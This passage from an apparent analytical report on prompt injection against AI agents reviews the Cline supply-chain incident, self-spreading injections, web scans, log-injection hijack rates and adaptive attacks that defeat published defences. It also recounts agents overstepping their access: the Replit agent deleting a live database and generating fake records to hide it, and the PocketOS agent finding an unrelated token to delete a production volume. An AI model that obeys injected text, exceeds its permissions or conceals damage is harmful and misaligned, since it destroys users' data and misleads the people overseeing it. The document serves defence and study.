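The token still worked because Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token during the clean-up on 9 February. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked every old token, a statement it later corrected. Removing the vulnerable agent had blocked that route to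 the token, but anyone who already had a copy could still use it.

#### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree about when the theft began. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan published it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, dates the attack to before publication. He found a deleted issue in an archive of public GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions had filed it on 28 January (UTC), with a title containing an injection copied from Khan's test repository, which had been public. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

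Bargury's dates fit the other evidence better. Khan noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind his own cache tool can cause. Cline also removed the triage agent on 9 February, so the attacker could not have used it to steal the token on 17 February and must have obtained the token earlier.

It is less certain that one person did everything. Bargury attributes both the injection and the altered package to glthub-actions with high confidence. But he could not recover the scripts that the account had used against Cline, and his report gives no direct evidence that the account's owner published the package. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw. Khan also considered the triage agent the most obvious cause of the cache failures, but he was not sure.

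Sources also disagree about how serious the incident was. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is legitimate software. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same release as malicious code. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such experiments. Even so, he objects to the official advisory's low severity rating. The rating is reasonable for what the package did, but much too low for what the stolen access allowed. Snyk points out that a more determined attacker could have put a hidden backdoor in the editor extension, which many developers' computers update automatically.

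### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often divide an intrusion into a sequence of stages called a kill chain and look for ways to interrupt each one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to prompt injection and sets out seven stages. The paper uses "promptware" to mean text, images or audio that make an application's model behave like malicious software.

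| Stage | What happens | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | The agent reads a ticket |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's safety training or the operator's rules | The ticket invents a reason to ignore a rule against deleting data |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for useful data and tools | The agent lists the tables and notices the cloud token |
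| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | The agent saves them in a customer's record |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions | The saved text tells it to look for further tickets from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or systems | A false order note influences the dispatch agent |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | An agent deletes the orders and their backups |

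An attack can skip or combine stages. For instance, the Cline attacker did not need the model to explore anything, because the project's configuration was public.

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found that at least 21 covered four or more stages. The paper's introduction gives the number as 15, but its table of cases supports the higher figure. No case from 2023 went beyond three stages, while several later ones reached five.

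The trend is real, but the threshold of four stages is easy to meet. Nearly every case in the table includes initial access, some form of override and a harmful result, so one more stage is enough. Hostile text that stays in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it can count as persistence, and an ordinary support ticket would count too. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the rising number of stages partly reflects what researchers chose to attempt.

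Lateral movement matters more for blast radius than the total number of stages. It appears in 11 of the 36 cases. In four of those, the agent misused broad permissions, while the others spread through channels such as email, code repositories and connected applications. Brodt and colleagues describe this as a change in the infection rate from 1:1 to 1:n, meaning that one successful injection can compromise several systems.

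### Injections that copy themselves

A self-spreading injection includes an instruction to copy it to a place where other agents will read it. If each affected agent exposes n others and a fraction p of them obey, each affected agent leads to an average of n × p new cases. The attack grows while n × p stays above 1, so an injection that works only half the time can spread widely if each affected agent writes to a channel that many others read.

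The first well-known demonstration, Morris II in March 2024, made email assistants include copies of the attack in outgoing messages. Zhang and colleagues went further in 2026 by attacking an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An affected agent got another agent to save the attacker's instructions in a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The second agent then ran the attacker's payload each time a session started and passed the instructions to other agents in shared chats.

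Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The procedure favored the attacker by allowing repeated attempts and follow-up messages to an agent that had not complied. The rate rose to 82% when the affected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The longest chains reached five hops. Chains that depended on agents repeating the text tended to stop because the models reworded it. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

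Rewording may not remain much of an obstacle to the spread of malicious instructions. Zha and Wang used language models to search for instructions that would still work after another model summarised or paraphrased them. In controlled tests, their attack passed through three hops between different agent frameworks. They are withholding the products' names and many of the measurements while developers work on fixes, so the paper offers little basis for estimating how often such an attack would succeed.

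Agents can also spread a goal by persuading one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one a belief to promote. That agent could only send messages, but other agents adopted the belief and recorded it in their memory files. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, agents abandoned their work and began probing their cloud environment.

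The researchers call this risk "real but currently limited". Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent. The warning addressed this kind of persuasion, so its success is little evidence that a warning would stop an injection disguised as part of a routine task.

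OpenAI found self-copying injections with GPT-Red, a model it trained to discover weaknesses in its other models (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). Cross describes the results OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. In one simulated test, an agent replied to an email and quoted the whole original message, including the injection. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. OpenAI's examples covered email, files, code comments and Slack messages. Each showed a single agent reproducing the injection, but none showed a second agent picking it up. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations.

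The closest known case to a real outbreak involves Microsoft Copilot for Word, a commercial product that people use every day. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When someone used the document as a source, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which could then infect the next one. Each further copy required someone to choose an infected document as a source. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026. Two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days with the problem still unresolved.

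Neither Måløy's demonstration nor the Cline attack shows an injection spreading by itself among real victims. The altered Cline package put a capable agent on other people's computers, but it contained no instruction for that agent to pass anything on. In March 2026, Lemmer-Webber's *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* called the Cline case the first real hint of an agent worm, though not quite one. That August, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still described such an attack as a future event.

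## What damage has happened so far?

The Cline attack is unusual because an injection against a working product appears to have led to real harm. In most other published events, either someone planted a destructive instruction that failed, or an agent destroyed data by accident, with no attacker involved. These accidents show how much damage an agent's permissions allow.

| Class | Main cases | Result |
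|---|---|---|
| Injection that caused damage | Cline (February 2026) | An altered software release, live for about eight hours |
| Destructive injection that failed | Amazon Q (July 2025); hostile web pages (2025–2026) | No confirmed damage |
| Accident without an attacker | Replit (July 2025); PocketOS (April 2026) | Deleted live databases; PocketOS got its data back |

### Injections that caused damage

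A confirmed case of a prompt injection emptying a company's database is harder to find than the Cline case. In 2025, Pedro and colleagues called such reports rare, and in August 2026 Infosecurity Magazine still described recorded incidents as limited.

Interest among attackers seems to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The most prominent case since then involved Alibaba Cloud. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that the company had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

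The Alibaba Cloud case shows that the operator of a service can place instructions where the agents using the service will read them. Alibaba Cloud was seeking information, so the case is not an example of destruction.

### The Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In July 2025, someone added a prompt to its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt contained instructions for an agent to return the user's computer to a nearly new state and to delete files and cloud resources. AWS then shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

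AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to an access token in the configuration of the system that builds the extension. The token's permissions were too broad, which let the attacker add code to the project's public repository. The release process then included that code automatically. AWS says the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems. AWS replaced the credentials, released version 1.85.0 and told users to remove the earlier version.

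The attacker gave 404 Media a different account, reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The attacker said they submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and planted the malicious code afterwards. They claimed that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and had enough access to do much more damage. 404 Media also thought the commands were unlikely to have wiped anyone's computer.

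The two accounts could both be true if the pull request gave the attacker a way to reach the token, but AWS's bulletin does not explain how the attacker got it. The boast about greater damage is plausible given AWS's description, because someone who can add code to an official release can also add working code. No safeguard that AWS describes stopped the prompt from running. If the attacker had written the file correctly, the result would have depended on whether the model followed the prompt and what it could access on each computer.

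The prompt arrived through the software supply chain, as part of the program itself, so a filter that checks web pages, tickets and tool results for hostile instructions would not have checked it. The attacker also needed a way to change Amazon's code, whereas an attacker in the shop example needs only a support ticket. The case shows that someone was willing to send a destructive prompt to real users, but it is poor evidence of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent through the data it reads.

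### Hostile text on the public web

Outsiders can search public web pages for injections, but not a company's support tickets or email. In 2026, three teams published results from searches of public web pages.

#### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of pages stored by Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

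Most of the genuine injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data. Some were meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google considered these unlikely to succeed, and they mostly seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

Google's scan found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The scan also missed most social media and any injection with unusual wording.

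News outlets presented the same results differently. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* includes both parts of the finding. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes traps for agents slowly spreading across the web.

#### Unit 42's detections

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, using data from the company's own monitoring of the web. The team classified 14.2% of attackers' intents as data destruction, second only to making the model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%.

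One page contained a hidden instruction for an AI agent to delete its database. Another page had instructions to erase the whole file system and then start a process that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. Unit 42 rated both critical, but it based its ratings on what the attacker wanted because it had little information about which techniques worked. A crude request to delete a database therefore gets the highest rating even if every current model would ignore it.

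Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection, and its evidence does show them publishing hostile text. Its most elaborate example is a scam page with 24 injection attempts aimed at automated advertising reviewers, but the team knew of no confirmed success against a real review system.

#### The largest count

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed numbers. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot (1.2 billion web addresses) for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. After reviewing 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

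This amounts to about eight pages per million in the Common Crawl portion. More than half of the injections were meant to make a model produce corrupted or useless output. Others were meant to assert copyright, protect personal information or expose automated visitors. Only 157, or 1.0%, were what the study calls command injections, such as instructions to delete database tables or a file system. They appeared on 24 hosts (roughly, websites).

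Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections. They took 100 different prompts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest for small models reading plain text, at 8%, and was 0.6% for models whose developers keep the weights private.

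Converting a page to plain text made models more likely to follow the injected instructions, possibly because it removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. The low rates for other formats are partly misleading, since about a fifth of runs using a page's full HTML failed with errors, mostly because the page was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

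None of the models had tools, so the experiment cannot show how often an agent would have deleted anything. Destructive prompts were also rare in the collection, so the sample probably contained very few. The 1.6% therefore mostly reflects requests for nonsense or a change of style, which a model may treat differently from a request to erase a disk.

#### Comparing the scans

| | Google | Unit 42 | Khodayari and colleagues |
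|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Palo Alto Networks' telemetry | 1.2 billion addresses from one snapshot, plus two scanning services |
| Destructive text | Found on some sites, no count | 14.2% of intents | 157 of 15,387 injections (1.0%) |
| Evidence about success | Researchers' judgement that it was unlikely | Severity rated by intent | Summaries only, by models without tools |

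Repeated copies of harmless prompts don't seem to explain the gap between 14.2% and 1.0%. Khodayari and colleagues counted every copy of an injection, which could make destructive prompts look rarer, but destructive prompts were also on only about 1% of the hosts. Unit 42's monitoring may pick up more malicious sites, or the teams may have labelled prompts differently. Unit 42 gives no totals, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

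Khodayari and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the affected Common Crawl pages with a copy archived a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy. Much of what the scans found is therefore long-standing text aimed at crawlers, rather than a new campaign against agents with write access.

For the shop, the most important limit of the scans is that they covered the public web and so missed private support tickets. A stranger would use such a ticket to send hostile text to a support agent. Site owners had written 78% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and only 1.4% came from users, for instance in comments. We can infer little from the low numbers on the web about how many hostile tickets companies receive.

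### Accidents without an attacker

#### Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) recounts that the user had told the agent not to touch the production environment, the systems that real customers use. The agent then tried to generate fake records that would hide the deletion.

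Like the rule against writing SQL in the job marketplace, the instruction did not change the agent's access to the database. The fake records created a second problem, because a user who checked only whether the tables contained data might have thought everything was fine.

#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His own account, the company's hosting provider and the press agree on most of what happened:

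1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent a single deletion command to Railway, the hosting provider, through Railway's API (the interface that programs use to send it commands).
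5. Railway deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the call deleted the database and all the backups stored with the volume. He estimated that the deletion took nine seconds, a figure ITPro used in the title of its article, *Nine seconds was all it took*.

Railway recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back, according to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but the company also keeps copies in another location in case of a disaster. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Deletions through the dashboard already had one.

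PocketOS and Railway divide the blame differently. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway never warned that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but concedes that its process did not make that option obvious. Neither company disputes that the token had far broader permissions than the job required.

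When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it matches the actual cause, so Railway's record of the command and the token is better evidence. Several commentators treated the reply as a confession. ITPro quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, who found it revealing because the agent admitted to bypassing explicit rules.

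Another Railway customer had a similar accident about two weeks earlier, on 13 April. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) describes how the customer, while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, used the same API command to delete the wrong one, which held production data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. A person could evidently make this mistake too, but an agent that searches for its own credentials can make it faster and with a token that no one intended it to use.

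Replit and PocketOS are the best-known cases of their kind, but there are others. Adversa AI, a security company, lists nine accidents with coding agents in 2025 and 2026, starting in June 2025, when Cursor erased everything on a developer's machine. The company notes that many tools ship with their safety options turned off, and suggests that people come to trust an agent more after weeks without trouble, which makes the eventual failure more damaging.

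### What do the accidents imply about attacks?

Many security specialists treat these accidents as previews of attacks, because Railway's API would have deleted the database even if a hostile instruction had led the agent to send the command. The API received a valid token and a valid command, and Abdelwahab says it handled the request just as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) attributes the failure to excessive access and fragile backups rather than to a rogue AI.

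The opposing view is that an accident says nothing about how often attackers succeed. An attack has to get through several steps, and its chance of causing damage can be written as

P(damage) = P(hostile text reaches the agent) × P(the model obeys) × P(the command takes effect),

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. The accidents show that the last term can be close to 1. They provide no information about the first, and very little about the second. A model that wrongly decides to delete a volume while fixing a problem might still refuse when a stranger's ticket tells it to.

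Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different decisions. Suppose the shop's agent obeys one hostile ticket in 1,000, and each ticket is an independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1% if the shop receives 10 hostile tickets and about 63% if it receives 1,000. The PocketOS case doesn't help the shop estimate which number is closer to its own, so the case can't justify a claim that such attacks are likely.

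The shop can justify removing the token without estimating the attack rate, because the support agent has no use for it. The token is a powerful credential left over from another task, the same weakness PocketOS had, and misusing it would do similar damage whether the cause was an injection or a mistake.

An attacker might be able to do more damage than these accidents did. The PocketOS agent sent one command and did not set out to destroy the backups. An attacker could have the agent delete the backups first, or make small changes that nobody notices for weeks. However, the PocketOS agent found the token while trying to solve a problem its user had given it. An injection would have to make the agent search for a credential for a task its user never requested, and some models may be less likely to do that.

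### Missing reports and inflated counts

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a deleted database. Crane's public account is unusual, and smaller cases may be reported only on a support forum. For example, johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, told Railway that its built-in agent had deleted a disk containing about 400 MB of production backups while investigating a connection error. The thread shows no replies. ITPro quotes Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point suggesting that many more incidents are happening quietly, but he gives no numbers.

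An attack can also be recorded as an accident. In the job marketplace, the user who triggered the injection saw a normal answer. If an agent suddenly deletes a table, investigators can tell an injection from an ordinary error only by examining the text the model had read. A company that doesn't keep that text may blame the model, so some cases in the third class could belong in the first. None of the published details suggest this happened at Replit or PocketOS.

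Reports can also overstate the damage. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported a total loss in May 2026. An automated reply from Railway pointed out that the user's screenshots marked the changes as discarded, so the deletion had never taken effect. A count of destroyed databases based on forum post titles would have wrongly included this one.

Article titles can also make a test look like a real incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post titled *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*. The original title, on the site of the security company Eve Security, began with "We asked an AI agent", which suggests that the company was running its own test.

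Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a vendor report, has the largest count of real damage. The company examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents had harmed organisations. In 188 of these, no outside attacker was involved. The outcomes included deleted databases, destructive cloud actions and runaway spending.

The other 156 cases cannot be assumed to be successful prompt injections, since an outsider can be involved in an incident in other ways, such as by using a stolen password. Cyera published its series on "the helpful agent problem" alongside the launch of a product it sells, Agent Guardian, so its definitions are worth checking. However, it discarded more than 95% of the reports it began with, which a company interested only in a large number would have had little reason to do.

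Surveys produce far higher figures. Claw Times describes an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance paper in which 65% of organisations reported at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. The most common consequences were data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%), which overlap. The Alliance carried out the research with Token Security, a vendor. The 65% figure cannot be converted into a number of damaging injections, because it depends on what each organisation considers an incident and combines data exposure with disruption and financial loss.

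Automated databases add another source of error. *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes text marked as AI-generated. It classifies a news article about attacks in general as an incident because the article describes harm that is already happening. A count of such entries reflects news coverage at least as much as events.

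AWS and Railway had a commercial reason to emphasise how little their customers lost, while companies selling protection have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. A better record would grade the evidence for each case and show who supplied it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) does this for a related subject, attacks in which the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had collected 289 cases, of which only 57 had sources from two or more independent publishers.

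## Can the model be relied on to refuse?

The accidents at Replit and PocketOS do not show how often a model obeys an attacker. Researchers measure that by planting hostile text where an agent will read it and counting how often the agent acts on it. The results range from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the agent's instructions, and whether the attacker may revise the text after a failure.

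### Instructions hidden in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems. These agents read logs, which are a program's records of its events and errors, and can run commands to fix the problems they find. An attacker can get text into a log without a cloud account. When a user's input makes an application fail, the application usually copies the input into its error message, which the agent reads while investigating. In the shop, a customer could get text into the log by typing something into the delivery form that the software can't process.

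Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in real Amazon cloud resources, surrounded by realistic material. Thirty-two were attacks containing commands that would, for example, widen an account's permissions or change a configuration. The other ten were harmless logs, for comparison. Eight models each processed every text five times under each version of the agent's instructions, for 160 attack trials per model per version. The test software intercepted every command so that none took effect, and it ended a trial at the first dangerous one.

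The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word. The influence rate is the share with any dangerous command, including one the model composed itself. The first three columns of figures are for agents told that they could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Recognised the attack | Hijack rate when told not to execute fixes |
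|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Six of the attacks were meant to make the agent run the attacker's code. They worked at least once against every model except the two from Anthropic, and in 29 of 30 trials each against Llama and Gemini. Shah also tried instructions that ordered the agent to apply any fix directly. Under these instructions, five models ran the attacker's code more often (GPT-4o went from 22 trials to 28), while Llama ran it less often, dropping from 29 to 19.

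Telling the agent to report its findings and not execute any fixes brought seven of the eight models below 2%. This is an ordinary prompt rule, like the rule against writing SQL in the job marketplace, and Shah did not write attacks designed to overcome it. The agents also kept their command tools, which an agent that only reports does not need. Without those tools, even Llama could not have run any commands.

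### Recognising an attack and resisting it

The two Claude models recognised most of the attacks, but both ran dangerous commands in more than 15% of trials. Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command as written, but in 31 of its 160 trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once judged a text suspicious, removed a web address intended for stealing data, and issued the rest of the command. This did not count as a hijack because the command no longer matched the original, even though it would still have changed a production setting as the attacker intended.

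Disguising the injected text strongly affected whether models followed it. Some texts were crude announcements of a system override, while others imitated a routine repair note and cited an invented procedure number. GPT-4o resisted one of the crude texts in all five trials and followed one of the disguised texts in all five. Devstral ran an injected command and gave as its reason that the logs documented the fix.

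Some models also ran dangerous commands on harmless logs, which makes the influence rates harder to interpret. Some of these logs described incidents that staff had already resolved and included the commands they had used. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials, and Opus 4.6 in 18%. Opus's rate under attack was slightly lower, at 15.6%, so the injections changed which dangerous commands it ran without making such commands more common. Sonnet 4.6 ran none on the harmless logs, which suggests that the hostile text did affect it. When instructed not to execute fixes, no model ran a dangerous command on a harmless log.

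### Guardrails on the same logs

Many operators add a guardrail, a separate classifier meant to detect malicious text or actions. Shah ran the logs through four of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, a log containing an explicit announcement of a system override. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also flagged one attack, along with a harmless log. Google's Model Armor flagged none.

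Amazon's Bedrock guardrail does not inspect tool results, so it never examined the attacks. Shah concludes that log formatting defeats the guardrails of all three major cloud providers, but the test supports this only for Microsoft and Google. The formatting does seem to be why those two guardrails failed, because they detected the same attacks without it. Timestamps, service names and error traces apparently make a hostile command look like routine operations.

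Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that guardrail bypasses are outside the scope of its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

### Limits of the log study

LogJack may overstate the danger to a typical business. Its agents could run any command, which many commercial agents cannot, and Shah did not test any commercial debugging agents. The models it tested are also no longer current. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest hijack rate in the study.

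Other parts of Shah's method may understate the risk. Shah wrote the attacks by hand and did not revise them after a failure. Each trial also ended at the first dangerous command, so in the 31 trials where Sonnet 4.6 ran a dangerous command of its own, the results don't show whether the model would have run the attacker's command next. Shah identified dangerous commands with fixed text patterns and did not check their accuracy, which could bias the rates in either direction.

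### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and keep rewriting the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences under those conditions. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

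The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed a hostile text, scored the defended system's response, and used the score to choose the next text. In one version, training on the scores made a language model better at writing attacks. In another, a model produced variations on the most successful texts so far. More than 500 people also tried to break defences in an online competition.

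| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
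| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the task without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. A defence can evidently be trained or designed to stop a known set of texts without becoming much harder to attack in general.

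One text that got past the Protect AI classifier claimed that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone moved a meeting. A classifier without access to the company's real policies has little basis for flagging this. If its operator makes it strict enough to do so, it will also block many ordinary messages.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) measured how defenses against prompt injection affect an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing email and bank accounts. A detector that halted the agent at any suspected injection stopped every attack on GPT-4o, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 69% to 7%. The paper's own filter deletes only the words that look like instructions to an AI and lets the agent continue. It cut attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% with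 no loss of usefulness. But this result comes from one of the benchmark's standard attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that tests with such attacks can be badly misleading.

The rates above 90% also don't predict how often attacks on the shop would succeed. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether an attacker could break each defence at all, so they allowed large amounts of computing. Against the classifiers, they also gave the attacking program each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. Someone sending support tickets might see only the reply. That may not protect the shop much, because the human competitors also had limited feedback. Collectively, they succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

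All 12 defences depend on how a model or classifier responds to hostile text. The results do not cover system designs that prevent untrusted text from determining which action the system takes.

### What model developers have done since

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks had failed and only training against attacks optimised during the training itself had given meaningful protection. OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models with GPT-Red, which it trained alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

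On OpenAI's replica of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. It then attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulation, without touching the live system, and used them to make the real agent perform two harmful writes, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

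Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a resistance rate of 99.79% against indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. Digital Applied (2026) took Anthropic's figures for coding agents from the Claude Fable 5 system card, and VentureBeat reported the figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

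| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Could the attacker adapt or retry? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | Up to 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 2.09% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
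| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.77% | Adaptive; average over all attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | 0.21% | Adaptive; average over all attempts |

The companies use different tests, so the table's results are not comparable between companies. Even one model's results vary widely by setting. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding tests, but attackers usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate there only to 57.1%.

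OpenAI's 0.21% rate averages every attempt, including GPT-Red's early failures, so a persistent attacker has a better chance than that. GPT-6 Astra also trained against the same kind of attacker that tested it, and a different kind might find other weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

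Some external evidence supports the trend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, got the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. But progress is uneven even within one generation. GPT-6 Sol fails to resist indirect injections about 2.9% of the time, roughly 14 times as often as GPT-6 Astra (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

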